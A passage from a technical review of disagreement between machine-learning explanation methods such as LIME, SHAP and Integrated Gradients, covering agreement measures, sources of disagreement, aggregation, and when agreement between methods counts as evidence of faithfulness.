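- Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that both lists contain.
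- Rank agreement is the share that both lists contain at the same position.
- Sign agreement is the share that both lists contain with the same sign.
- Signed rank agreement is the share with the same position and the same sign.

The other two measures use any set of features the user cares about. Rank correlation (Spearman's coefficient) ranges from −1 to 1, like Kendall's tau. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both lists put in the same order.

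We can try the measures on the refused applicant (0,1,0), who lost her job and then her guarantor. Her interventional scores are −5/24 for income, 1/24 for having no debts and −1/3 for the guarantor. Her causal scores are −11/24, 1/24 and −1/12. The interventional order is therefore x3, x1, x2, and the causal order is x1, x3, x2.

| Measure | Value | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement, top 2 | 1 | Both lists have x1 and x3 in the top two |
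| Rank agreement, top 2 | 0 | x1 and x3 swap places |
| Sign agreement, top 2 | 1 | Both features have negative scores in both lists |
| Signed rank agreement, top 2 | 0 | The signs match but the positions don't |
| Rank correlation, all 3 | 0.5 | 1 − 6 × (1 + 0 + 1) / (3 × 8) |
| Pairwise rank agreement, all 3 | 0.67 | The lists differ only on x1 against x3 |

So the same two explanations can agree perfectly or not at all, depending on the measure. Both are correct, because one describes the classifier alone and the other describes a world in which having a guarantor depends on income. Whether either explanation is correct doesn't affect any of the six numbers.

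### What the researchers found

The measures grew out of interviews with 25 data scientists at three American companies in technology and finance, all of whom used methods such as LIME and SHAP in their daily work. Of the 25, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often met disagreements. Asked what counted as a disagreement, 21 said a difference in which features ranked at the top, 19 a difference in the features' signs, 18 a difference in the order of the top features, and 16 a difference in the relative order of particular features they cared about. One data scientist had seen an explanation in which a bankruptcy counted towards a loan refusal and another in which it counted against it.

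Twenty-four of the 25 thought that one cannot compare the scores themselves across methods, because LIME's are weights in a linear model while SHAP's are shares of an output. The six measures therefore ignore the size of the scores once they have ranked the features. So if one method scores two features 0.50 and 0.49 and another scores them 0.49 and 0.50, the methods' rank agreement is zero, though hardly anyone would care about the difference.

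Krishna and colleagues then applied the measures to four datasets.

| Data | Features | Models |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS: 4,937 defendants, with a low or high risk of reoffending | 7 | Logistic regression, neural network, random forest, boosted trees |
| German Credit: 1,000 loan applicants | 20 | The same four kinds |
| AG News: 127,600 sentences from news articles | Words | LSTM, a neural network for sequences |
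| ImageNet: photographs in 1,000 categories | Pixels or larger regions | ResNet-18, an image network |

They compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP (which estimates SHAP scores from samples), the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad.

For the neural network on COMPAS, 14 of the 15 possible pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for several defendants. But the plain gradient and SmoothGrad consistently gave similar results, as did gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. A method from one of these two pairs tended to disagree with a method from the other.

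Disagreement was stronger for the news sentences. Rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs. The researchers describe this as disagreement on over 90% of the top features. That is misleading because rank agreement counts a shared word as a disagreement even if it is only one place lower in the other list. The plain gradient and gradient times input had a feature agreement of 0.61 on these sentences.

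The results for photographs depended on what counted as a feature. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions of a picture, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001. Most pixels hardly matter to the prediction, so two methods could agree about the important parts of a picture and still have a correlation near zero across all its pixels.

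### How much agreement to expect by chance

Two lists can share features by chance. As in the comparison of SHAP with nuSHAP, two random lists of k out of n features have k/n of their features in common on average, so the average feature agreement between random top-three lists is 37.5% with 8 features and 15% with 20. For rank agreement, the chance that both lists have the same feature at a given position is 1/n, so the average is 1/n for lists of any length.

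The next table, which is not from the paper, gives the average for random lists with random signs, using the list sizes from Krishna and colleagues. The 44 in the last column is approximate, because they chose 11 words as about a quarter of the average sentence.

| Measure | Top 5 of 7 (COMPAS) | Top 5 of 20 (German Credit) | Top 11 of 44 (news) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
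| Sign agreement | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Rank agreement | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Signed rank agreement | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Pairwise rank agreement, all features | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rank correlation, all features | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Krishna and colleagues call a disagreement non-trivial if the rank correlation is below 0.5 or any of the other measures is below 0.75. On COMPAS, random lists almost reach 0.75 for feature agreement, and no two lists can score below 0.6, because any two sets of five features chosen from seven share at least three. The same threshold is much stricter for signed rank agreement, where random lists score 0.07.

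Krishna and colleagues also report that, on COMPAS, feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement tended to be higher than the other four measures. Random lists would show the same pattern. They found lower rank agreement on German Credit than on COMPAS, and think the larger number of features may be the cause. The rank agreement expected from random lists falls from 1/7 on COMPAS to 1/20 on German Credit, so some drop would be expected even if the methods were no worse at agreeing.

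They found that rank agreement fell as the lists got longer. Rank agreement would stay the same for random lists, so the fall means that the methods agree more about the most important features than about those further down.

### How practitioners chose between explanations

For a second study, Krishna and colleagues recruited 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from companies. Twelve of the 25 had also taken part in the interviews. Each person saw five pairs of explanations for a COMPAS prediction, with scores for all seven features, and judged how far the explanations in each pair agreed. They answered "completely agree" 4% of the time, "mostly agree" 28%, "mostly disagree" 50% and "completely disagree" 18%.

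These percentages don't measure how often people would see disagreement in practice, because the researchers chose the pairs deliberately. It is unclear whether their choice favored disagreement or agreement. According to the main text, they selected for high disagreement, but according to an appendix, they chose the defendant with the highest rank correlation for each pair of methods.

The researchers asked people who saw any disagreement which explanation they would rely on. In 38% of cases they answered "it depends". People chose KernelSHAP in two thirds of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient times input in only 7%. The most common reasons were that one method had a better theory or a more recent paper (33%), that its explanation matched intuition better (32%), and that LIME and SHAP suit data in tables (23%). Only the second reason concerns the particular explanation they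 were shown, and choosing on that basis favours explanations that confirm what people already believe.

The paper's best-known figure is that 86% of the participants who said they met disagreements in their own work resolved them by ad hoc rules or didn't know how to resolve them. That is 12 of 14 people, in a study of 25. Seven of the 12 used personal rules, such as picking a favourite method, and five had no clear approach. The other two would measure how faithful each explanation is. Most or all of the 12 probably belonged to mailing lists about explainable machine learning. If even they have no good procedure, others are unlikely to do better, but the study is too small to show how common the problem is.

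### What a feature list leaves out

All six measures compare lists of scores. To compare a rule or a counterfactual with such a list, we have to reduce it to the features it mentions, which discards its claim about how those features relate to the prediction.

For the approved applicant (1,1,1), the rule {1,2} does not overlap with SHAP's top feature, x3, yet both explanations are true. Her other rule, {3}, would overlap completely. The measured overlap therefore depends on which of the possible rules, sometimes dozens, a program returns.

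Explanations with zero overlap can also contradict each other. "A steady income guarantees approval" and "changing only debts and guarantor can lead to refusal" have no feature in common, but they can't both be true. Explanations with perfect overlap can be incompatible too. "Any income below 500 guarantees refusal" and "any income below 600 guarantees approval" both reduce to the list {income}, but they contradict each other for everyone who earns less than 500.

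The measures are also hard to apply to rules, because the features in a rule have no order and no sign. Researchers could rank the features by how often each occurs, as they did to compare DiCE's counterfactuals with LIME and SHAP, but a low correlation might then result from the counting. *XALIGN* notes that several well-known tools for comparing models visually don't support analysing a model's rules and attributions together. It treats disagreement as a source of insight, which makes sense if users can still see what each explanation shows.

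### Four sources of disagreement

Two explanations can name different features for at least four reasons.

| Source | Example from the lender's classifier | Is at least one explanation wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions | The rule {1,2} leaves out x3, which SHAP ranks first | Not necessarily |
| Different settings | x3 scores 5/24 compared with the average and 2/3 compared with (0,0,0) | Not necessarily |
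| Estimation error | A program that samples only the order x1, x2, x3 gives x3 a score of 0 instead of 5/24 | Yes |
| Different models | {1} is a rule for a classifier that approves if x1 or x3 is 1, but not for the lender's | Not necessarily |

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show how much can come from the settings. They prove that eight popular methods all approximate the model f near an input x0 by a weighted sum g. Each method chooses the g that minimises

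E[ℓ(f, g, x0, ξ)]

where ξ is a random alteration of the input and ℓ measures the mismatch between f and g. The methods differ only in how they alter the input, which defines the neighbourhood, and in how they measure the mismatch:

- The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME (a variant of LIME) add small random amounts to the features.
- Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients scale the whole input.
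- LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion, which removes one feature at a time, switch features off.

The choice of neighbourhood alone can change the scores completely. Occlusion gives every feature of the applicant (1,1,1) a score of 0, because removing any single feature does not lead to a refusal. A weighted sum fitted to all eight inputs instead gives the features weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 3/4.

Methods can differ even when the model is a weighted sum. Suppose a lender rates people by 2 × income + savings, and someone has an income of 1 and savings of 5. The methods that add small amounts return the weights, 2 for income and 1 for savings. The other methods multiply each weight by the feature's value, giving 2 for income and 5 for savings. The two rankings are opposite, but neither is wrong. This explains why the plain gradient and SmoothGrad agreed with each other on COMPAS but not with gradient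 times input or Integrated Gradients. Han and colleagues found the same grouping in 100 test cases from a dataset on life expectancy, and similar results on home-equity credit.

They also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. However well an explanation fits the model in one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least the distance between the model and the closest available simple model. The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. The proof constructs the bad neighbourhood around an input that the explanation gets wrong, so it doesn't show that the explanation fails in neighbourhoods that matter. If the model is itself a weighted sum, the distance is zero and the theorem rules out nothing.

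Their experiment is more useful. They altered the features that each method ranked lowest and measured how much the output changed. When they set these features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion and the two scaling methods did best. When they added random noise, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. So which method does best depends largely on the choice of test. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* compares several metrics for tabular data and finds that they disagree too, so we can't always settle a dispute between explanations by measuring their faithfulness.

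Han and colleagues recommend methods that recover the model exactly whenever it is simple enough. For continuous features this favours the methods that add small amounts, which give 2 and 1 in the rating example. Those are the right numbers for someone who wants to know how one more unit of income or savings would change her rating, but if she wants to know where her rating of 7 came from, she needs 2 and 5. The recommendation is sound once we have chosen the first question, but it isn't a reason to choose that question over the other.

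Estimation error probably explains little of what Krishna and colleagues found, because they either took enough samples for the explanations to stabilize or used many more than earlier work recommends, such as 200 instead of 50 for SmoothGrad on images. Estimation error may matter more in ordinary use with default settings.

Sarpong and Commey propose a procedure for separating these sources when two attribution methods disagree:

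1. Check that both methods explain the same output and use the same features.
2. Compare how they fill in missing features and which baselines they use.
3. Estimate each method's error by running it again with a larger budget.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if everything else matches.

By this standard, the plain gradient and KernelSHAP don't substantively disagree when their results differ, because they calculate different quantities. Sarpong and Commey say it would be strange if the two methods agreed. Their procedure works only if people report their settings.

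*GRANITE* (2026) further separates two of the settings: how a method fills in missing features and how it credits effects that depend on several features together. Differences in how methods fill in missing features can cause disagreement even without joint effects, as they did for the company pension.

Disagreement between models needs a separate check. The classifier "x1 or x3" differs from the lender's only for the applicant (1,0,0). If the lender's files contain no such applicant, the two classifiers are equally accurate on those files but have different rules for (1,1,1). *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* tests this kind of disagreement by comparing SHAP attributions only between models whose predictions agree. It finds that the attributions differ mainly because of the type of model, such as trees or weighted sums.

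*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) argues that any claim that explanations are stable must name both the model and the explanation method. It cites a study of chest X-rays in which the heat-map method with the most repeatable results on one neural network performed differently on another.

Krishna and colleagues found at least as much disagreement for neural networks as for logistic regression. They suggest that complex models are harder to explain correctly, so different methods are more likely to produce different false explanations. Han and colleagues' results also allow the interpretation that each explanation may be accurate in its own neighbourhood, since the choice of neighbourhood matters more when a model's behaviour varies more from place to place.

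### Averaging explanations

If explanations disagree, the easiest remedy is to average them. Whether this makes them more faithful depends on the source of the disagreement.

When several runs of KernelSHAP use the same settings and differ only by sampling error, the squared error of their average can't exceed the average of their squared errors. So averaging the runs is expected to do at least as well as picking one at random. Exact SHAP scores are also averages, taken over the possible orders of learning the features.

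When two explanations answer different questions, their average doesn't answer either one. Averaging the interventional and causal scores for the refused applicant (0,1,0) gives −1/3 to income, 1/24 to having no debts and −5/24 to the guarantor. The income score of −1/3 doesn't describe the effect of editing her file or of her losing her job. Averaging removes the disagreement only by replacing two correct lists of scores with a single list.

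In 2019, Rieger and Hansen proposed aggregating explanation methods to make explanations more stable and robust. *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (2025) proposes aggregating ranks. Using ranks avoids the problem of combining scores on different scales, but the methods can still address different questions. In the rating example, one ranking puts income first and the other puts savings first, so averaging the ranks gives a tie, which is the wrong answer to both questions.

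One participant in the Krishna study had a better idea of how to combine explanations. This person would note that age "might be doing weird things" while length of stay and race both counted against the prediction. This kind of summary keeps what the explanations agree on and flags the rest.

*GRANITE* looks for regions of inputs in which the explanations agree. Among the lender's applicants with a steady income and no guarantor, for example, the output depends only on debts, so methods restricted to this group have no joint effects to divide up. Explanations can be simpler and more accurate within such a region. But among applicants with a guarantor, the classifier always approves, so every feature scores 0. All the methods would then agree about the applicant (1,1,1), but their explanations would leave out her guarantor, who is the reason she belongs to the region.

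### Training a model so that its explainers agree

Schwarzschild and colleagues change the model rather than the explanations. Their method, PEAR, penalises a neural network during training when two chosen explanation methods disagree about it, so the network learns to balance accurate predictions against agreement. It needs both aims, because a classifier that approved everyone would get zero scores from every explanation method, which would count as perfect agreement.

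*Can PEAR Make Deep Learning Easier to Trust?* describes its gains in agreement as modest. Even large gains wouldn't show that the explanations had become more faithful. The gradient is the model's exact slope both before and after such training, so training can't make it a more accurate description of the slope. If the penalty makes the model behave more like a weighted sum, though, the slope at one input may become a better guide to what happens further away. A simpler model still doesn't guarantee agreement, because gradients and gradient-times-input scores can disagree even about a weighted sum, as in the rating example.

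The method also can't resolve a disagreement about a decision already made. If a lender refuses someone a loan and then retrains its classifier, the explanations of the new classifier agree, but the applicant still has two different explanations of why the old one refused her.

### Turning attributions into rules

Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2025), in *CFIRE*, use attributions to build rules that describe a whole model. For each class, their program goes through the following steps:

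1. Take a sample of inputs that the model assigns to the class, and score their features with an attribution method.
2. For each input, keep the features that have more than 1% of the total absolute score.
3. Find groups of features that are often important together, and extend each group with every feature that is always important alongside it.
4. For each group, draw the smallest box around the values of the inputs concerned, such as "petal length between 1 and 1.7 and petal width between 0.1 and 0.5". If the box contains inputs from other classes, use a decision tree to divide it into smaller boxes.
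5. Select a small number of boxes that together cover as many of the inputs as possible.

The paper's title describes this as combining local explanations, but it combines explanations of different inputs from the same method. The program runs separately with KernelSHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients, and keeps the set of rules that best reproduces the model's predictions. It therefore selects for faithfulness and does not change the disagreement between the methods.

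Müller and colleagues tested it on 700 small neural networks, 50 for each of 14 datasets. They measured faithfulness by the F1 score, which is 1 if the rules reproduce the model's classes perfectly and lower if they make errors or don't cover some inputs. They also measured agreement between the rules and the attributions, as the share of features in the rules applicable to an input that the attribution method had marked as important for that input. The table gives the average F1 score for six datasets, with this share in brackets.

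| Dataset | Best of three selected | KernelSHAP only | LIME only | Integrated Gradients only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| btsc (blood donation) | 0.93 (0.72) | 0.92 (0.77) | 0.91 (0.58) | 0.90 (0.98) |
| breastw | 0.96 (0.74) | 0.97 (0.87) | 0.95 (0.35) | 0.91 (0.49) |
| wine | 0.66 (0.96) | 0.66 (0.96) | 0.70 (0.93) | 0.40 (0.98) |
| diggle | 0.85 (0.99) | 0.85 (0.99) | 0.84 (0.90) | 0.68 (0.96) |
| abalone | 0.81 (0.76) | 0.81 (0.71) | 0.80 (0.77) | 0.75 (0.90) |
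| beans | 0.91 (0.88) | 0.92 (0.89) | 0.89 (0.82) | 0.91 (0.93) |

Selecting among the three methods mainly protects against a bad choice. On the wine dataset it avoids the poor rules from Integrated Gradients, but it is never much better than the best single method on these six datasets, and is sometimes slightly worse. The protection is still valuable because a user doesn't know in advance which method will be best. Only 120 of the 696 networks that the researchers could compare had a single method that was best for F1, precision, coverage and number of rules at once.

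The numbers in brackets are a poor guide to faithfulness. On wine, the rules from Integrated Gradients almost always used features that the method had marked as important, but they reproduced the model worst. On breastw, LIME had marked only about a third of the features in its rules as important for the given input, yet the rules still had an F1 score of 0.95. Another problem is that a method that marked every feature as important would always score 1.

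CFIRE did better than Anchors on average on 13 of the 14 datasets when both could use the same number of rules, though in five cases the difference was small relative to the variation between networks. When Anchors could use as many rules as it needed, it was better on eight. But the limit made Anchors fail to give usable rules for every class in 564 of the 700 cases, against 13 for CFIRE, so the comparison with a limit is better evidence about short summaries than about the quality of single rules.

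Two sets of rules can both have good F1 scores and still be very different. For one network that predicts whether people will donate blood, the rules from LIME and from Integrated Gradients have F1 scores of 0.899 and 0.895. LIME's rules use how recently people last donated to identify those who will donate, while the rules from Integrated Gradients use it to identify those who won't.

These rules also don't guarantee the output they predict. One of LIME's rules predicts no donation if the total amount given so far is between 250 and 4,250. Another predicts a donation if the amount is between 1,250 and 8,500 and the recency is between 1 and 4. Someone with an amount of 3,000 and a recency of 2 fits both. The program then follows the rule that has been more accurate. This is reasonable for making a prediction, but at least one of the rules is false if we read them as "if these values, then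 this output".

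## When agreement is evidence that an explanation is right

Averaging explanations or retraining a model can produce agreement without making any explanation more faithful. But when methods agree without either step, researchers often take this as a sign that the explanations are right. For example, *EXCODER* (2026), which explains models of time series, takes high agreement between methods to suggest that the highlighted features are "truly influential" and not artefacts of one method. The strength of this inference depends mainly on how easily the methods could have made the same mistake.

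### The argument from independent methods

The biologist Richard Levins wrote in 1966 that truth is "the intersection of independent lies". Every model of an ecosystem is false somewhere because it simplifies. But if several models that simplify in different ways give the same result, the result probably doesn't come from any one simplification. The philosopher William Wimsatt later extended this idea, called robustness analysis, to measurement and experiment. We trust a temperature reading more if a mercury thermometer and an electronic one agree, because they are unlikely to be wrong in the same way. Wimsatt also warned that robustness can be illusory if the methods share an unnoticed assumption.

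*Grounds for trust* (2019) argues that if a sufficiently varied set of computer simulation models all show some property, the real phenomenon very probably shows it too. In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) apply this reasoning to explanation methods. Because we usually don't know the correct explanation of a prediction, they consider consistency the only generally available way to make explanations more trustworthy. That goes too far, since we can check a counterfactual with a single query to the model. The argument matters more for a list of scores from a large model, which is much harder to check.

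We can calculate how much agreement can add to the evidence for an explanation. Suppose "main driver" has a precise meaning, such as the feature with the highest exact interventional SHAP score. Before seeing any explanation, we give one feature a probability of 0.5 of being the main driver. Each method names this feature with probability 0.8 if it is the main driver and 0.3 if it isn't. If one method names it, Bayes' theorem gives a new probability of 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3) = 0.73. The other rows of the table follow in the same way.

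| What we observe | Chance of this if it is the main driver | Chance of this if it isn't | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One method names it | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.73 |
| Two independent methods both name it | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.88 |
| Two methods that always coincide both name it | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.73 |
| Two methods both name it, but the second copies the first half the time | 0.72 | 0.195 | 0.79 |
| Of two independent methods, only the first names it | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.43 |

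Two independent methods both name the wrong feature only 9% of the time, so their agreement is strong evidence that they are right. If the second method copies the first half the time, this figure more than doubles, and the copying removes over half of the benefit of the second method. Copying doesn't change the last row, because the methods can disagree only when the second isn't copying.

The argument needs four conditions:

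- Each method is more likely to name the feature if it is the main driver than if it isn't.
- The errors are separate. Once we know whether the feature is the main driver, one method's answer tells us nothing more about the other's.
- The methods make claims about the same thing.
- We see all the results, or at least know how somebody selected the ones we see.

### When more variety confirms less

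The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in 2003 that two reports from one source can confirm a claim more than two reports from different sources.

Suppose a program has a 0.2 probability of working. If it works, it is always right about whether our feature is the main driver. Otherwise, it picks one of the model's five features at random on every run. Starting again from a probability of 0.5 that our feature is the main driver, one run that names it raises the probability to 0.69. If two separate programs of this kind each name it once, the probability is 0.84. If one program names it on two runs, the probability is 0.88, because a broken program rarely picks the same feature twice, so the repetition is also evidence that the program works. In general, two agreeing runs of one source are stronger evidence than one run each of two separate sources if (1 − r)(1 − a) is more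 than 1/2, where r is the chance that a source works and a is the chance that a broken one names the feature.

Explanation programs seldom fail like this. A program with an unsuitable baseline will probably give the same misleading answer on every run, so a second run leaves the probability at 0.69. Running LIME again with a new random seed can therefore reveal sampling noise but not a bad choice of neighbourhood. François Claveau found in 2013 that varied sources regain their advantage over a single source when unreliable sources are systematically biased instead of giving random answers, though even then more independence doesn't always mean more confirmation.

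Unanimous agreement among many methods can be weaker evidence than agreement among a few. Suppose there is a 5% chance that all the methods share a flaw, such as a bug in the code that prepares the data, that makes them select our feature whether or not it is the main driver. Otherwise the methods are independent and as accurate as in the table. If two methods select the feature, the probability that it is the main driver is 0.83, and if four do, it is 0.88. But the probability falls to 0.75 if ten methods all select it, and to 0.55 if twenty do. Ten independent methods would all select the real main driver only 11% of the time, so perfect agreement suggests a shared flaw. Gunn and colleagues described the same effect in 2016 for unanimous eyewitnesses.

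### Errors that explanation methods share

Explanation methods can share errors when they query the model on the same inputs. For the approved applicant (1,1,1), occlusion scores every feature 0, and a search for counterfactuals that change only one feature finds none. Both methods test only (0,1,1), (1,0,1) and (1,1,0), so the search couldn't have corrected occlusion, and their agreement isn't further evidence that no feature matters.

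LIME and SHAP use different samples, but both can query the model on unrealistic inputs, as *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) notes. Earlier researchers exploited this weakness by building biased models to fool both methods. Such a model discriminates against real people but behaves without bias on inputs it detects as artificial. The two explanations may then agree that the model relies on a harmless feature, misleading anyone who wants to know how it treats actual applicants.

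A shared baseline has a similar effect. Sarpong and Commey consider a model that returns x1 × x2 and explain its output for the input (1,1). With a baseline of (0,0), both Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give each feature 1/2. With a baseline of (1,0), both give 0 to x1 and 1 to x2. The methods agree in both cases, so their agreement can't show which baseline to use.

These methods also all express their answer as a sum with one number for each feature. A model that returns (x1 + x2)/2 also gets the scores 1/2 and 1/2 against the same baseline, (0,0). Each feature contributes separately in that model, while in the first model neither has any effect without the other. Adding more methods of this form wouldn't necessarily reveal the difference.

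*Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025) found that feature rankings from tree-based methods were relatively consistent with each other, as were those from linear methods. Agreement within such a family is weaker evidence that an explanation is right than agreement between families, because methods in the same family are more likely to make the same errors.

The same problem arises when language models write the explanations. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) generates many explanations from different starting templates and keeps the claims that more than half of the explanations support. It argues that claims recurring across "independently seeded" explanations are far more likely to be true of the data. But different templates don't make the errors independent, because a language model that writes all the explanations may repeat a false but plausible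 claim in most of them.

To detect such blind agreement, Schuster and Boge propose checking whether the methods give different explanations for clearly different models or cases, as they should. They cite a study in which several kinds of heat map looked strikingly similar for trained image networks and for untrained ones with random settings. If two of these methods agree about a trained network, that is almost no evidence of what the network learned, because they would have agreed anyway.

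They also require each method to give similar explanations for similar cases. This requirement is reasonable for most scores but not for recourse, because Fokkema and colleagues proved that good advice sometimes has to change abruptly between similar cases.

### Agreement that follows from a proof

When explanations are guaranteed to agree, their agreement gives no further evidence about the model. For example, an abductive and a contrastive explanation of the same prediction always share a feature. Similarly, once we know that {3} is the only single-feature rule for (1,1,1), we can deduce that SHAP ranks x3 first.

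Agreement can also be evidence when two programs calculate the same quantity. KernelSHAP gives exact Shapley values if it uses every combination of features, and TreeSHAP calculates them exactly for models built from trees. If both fill in missing features the same way, their agreement shows that KernelSHAP sampled enough combinations, but not that Shapley values were the right thing to calculate.

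*XALIGN* compares TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME on the German Credit data. All three showed similar patterns for the length of the loan, its amount and the status of the applicant's bank account. *XALIGN* treats this as stronger evidence that the explanation isn't an artefact of one technique, but adds that it doesn't prove the learned relationship correct or causal. This is fair, but the three methods aren't three independent checks, because TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP both estimate Shapley values. LIME calculates something different, but it too may rely on unrealistic inputs.

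### When disagreement counts against faithfulness

In the table, disagreement between two independent methods lowers the probability from 0.73 to 0.43. But this assumes that "main driver" means the same thing for both methods.

*Position* (2026), a paper on models of DNA sequences, argues that reliable methods should give consistent results. The highest average rank correlation it found between two methods was 0.373, for LIME and a method that mutates the sequence, and one pair that included Integrated Gradients had −0.021. These low correlations show that the methods aren't interchangeable, but they aren't good evidence that any of them is unfaithful. The effect of a mutation and a position's share of the difference from a baseline are different quantities, so correct explanations of each kind could rank the positions differently.

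*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) used LIME and a version of Integrated Gradients to rank possible explanations of a language model's answers to 10,880 questions. The two methods ranked the same explanation first only about 20% of the time. Training the model to score better under one method mostly didn't improve its score under the other, which suggests that the methods measure different things.

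*Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) argues that explanation methods rest on different assumptions about what an explanation is and how we can know it, so comparing them may be "difficult or meaningless". If this were true in general, agreement between such methods would be as uninformative as disagreement. But methods that answer different questions can still support the same weaker claim. A nonzero interventional score for income and a counterfactual that changes only income both imply that the classifier uses income. We can compare the methods on that claim even though they give different information about income.

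Schuster and Boge require the methods to have the same goal, but their examples of goals, such as explaining an individual decision, are broad. LIME, SHAP and occlusion all explain individual decisions, and they can give different scores that are all correct. Requiring agreement before trusting an explanation is therefore too strict unless we define the goal much more precisely.

### Choosing which explanations to show

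So far we have assumed that we see every result. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, describe how a company could choose an explanation that suits it without touching the model or the data:

- It can switch to another explanation method.
- It can change the settings, or use a different program for the same method.
- It can run a program that involves chance until it likes the result, or pick from several explanations that the program offers.

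Goethals and colleagues applied ten counterfactual programs to one refused applicant in an Australian credit dataset. One found no counterfactual, and the others gave widely varying answers. They say that someone could get any of the applicant's features into the explanation by switching programs. Some programs, such as DiCE, let the user list the features that may appear. If a company leaves gender off the list, no counterfactual will reveal discrimination by gender.

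The explanations chosen this way can all be technically correct. Whether the choice is harmful depends on whose interests it serves. Goethals and colleagues use Bordt and co-authors' distinction between cooperative and adversarial settings. Data scientists who debug their own company's model want to find its faults, so several explanations help them. A bank that has refused a loan may prefer an explanation that doesn't help the applicant complain.

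Selection can also produce agreement. Suppose a bank wants to say that income was the main driver of a refusal. It runs ten independent methods, each as accurate as those in the table, and shows the applicant two that name income if it can find them. Even if income wasn't the main driver, the bank will find two such methods 85% of the time. If the applicant knows what the bank did, the two explanations should raise her probability that income was the main driver from 0.5 to only 0.54, rather than 0.88. If she also learns that the other eight methods didn't name income, her probability should fall to about 0.0003.

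A researcher can make a similar selection without being dishonest, by adjusting the settings until two methods agree and then stopping. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which varies seven choices that researchers make when they look for circuits, warns that such flexibility can "manufacture" a claim that an explanation is stable. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that researchers in psychology and the social sciences responded to a similar problem by registering their analyses in advance and correcting for the number of tests they ran. For explanations, this would mean fixing the methods and settings beforehand and reporting every result. An applicant would have to rely on a regulator or auditor to enforce this.

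### Agreement with experts

People also judge explanations by whether they match expert knowledge, but this tests the model and the explanation together. If a model predicts illness from the brand of the scanner, a faithful explanation will cite the brand and so won't match what doctors know about the illness.

Brankovic, Huang and colleagues, in *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed Using EMR*, compared explanations with clinical knowledge at two Australian hospitals. One task was to predict whether a child would return to hospital within 30 days, for which they used logistic regression, boosted trees and a neural network. They compared the regression's coefficients with explanations from SHAP and from Deep Taylor Decomposition, which traces a network's output back to its inputs. The explanations therefore seem to describe different models, which could account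 for much of the disagreement between them.

SHAP, Deep Taylor and the regression all ranked the number of previous hospital stays first. SHAP and Deep Taylor shared no other feature in their top fives, while SHAP and the regression shared two more. Experts had suggested five predictors, including previous emergency visits and age. Brankovic and colleagues report that the regression's top five contained only one of these, and that SHAP's and Deep Taylor's each contained at least three. Their printed lists support this count for Deep Taylor, but the SHAP list has only one clear match, or two if we count length of stay as the experts' "stay longer than a day".

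In either case, agreement between methods was a poor guide to agreement with experts. SHAP agreed most with the regression, which matched the experts worst, and least with Deep Taylor, which matched them best. These results don't show which explanation was most faithful to its own model, because a model can predict readmission from features that the experts wouldn't have chosen.

*AGRI-Fidelity* (2026), on detecting disease in poultry from sound, warns that several methods may agree on a constant background noise, making this spurious feature appear robust. If the model uses the noise, the methods are right about the model, and the fault is in what it learned. If it doesn't, the methods share an error. A vet can tell us that the noise has nothing to do with the disease, but finding out whether the model uses it requires an experiment on the model.

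### Does agreement predict faithfulness?

Testing whether explanations are more often faithful when methods agree could settle much of this. As of October 2026, no published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to do this directly for the scores of input features. Schuster and Boge, whose paper is purely conceptual, also say that future work must determine how strongly agreement is associated with correct explanations.

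The closest full test compares explanations across models instead of across methods. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, simulated datasets in which they knew how each feature affected the outcome. For each dataset they took several models of nearly equal accuracy, explained them all with SHAP or all with LIME, and measured how similar the feature rankings were. They then checked whether datasets with more agreement also had more accurate explanations. The table gives the correlations.

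| | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement of explanations, with correct ranking of features | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Agreement of explanations, with correct direction of effects | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Agreement of predictions, with correct ranking of features | 0.09 | 0.02 |

The correlations of 0.79 and 0.70 are high, so agreement between accurate models is useful for judging whether a ranking reflects the data. It is less useful for judging whether a feature raises or lowers the outcome, because the measure of agreement ignores signs. Wang and colleagues sensibly treat low agreement as a warning but don't assume that high agreement guarantees an explanation is right.

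But "correct" here means true of the simulated world, not of the model, so a faithful explanation of a model that has learned the wrong pattern counts as incorrect. The study also can't show what happens when different methods explain the same model, because each comparison used only one method.

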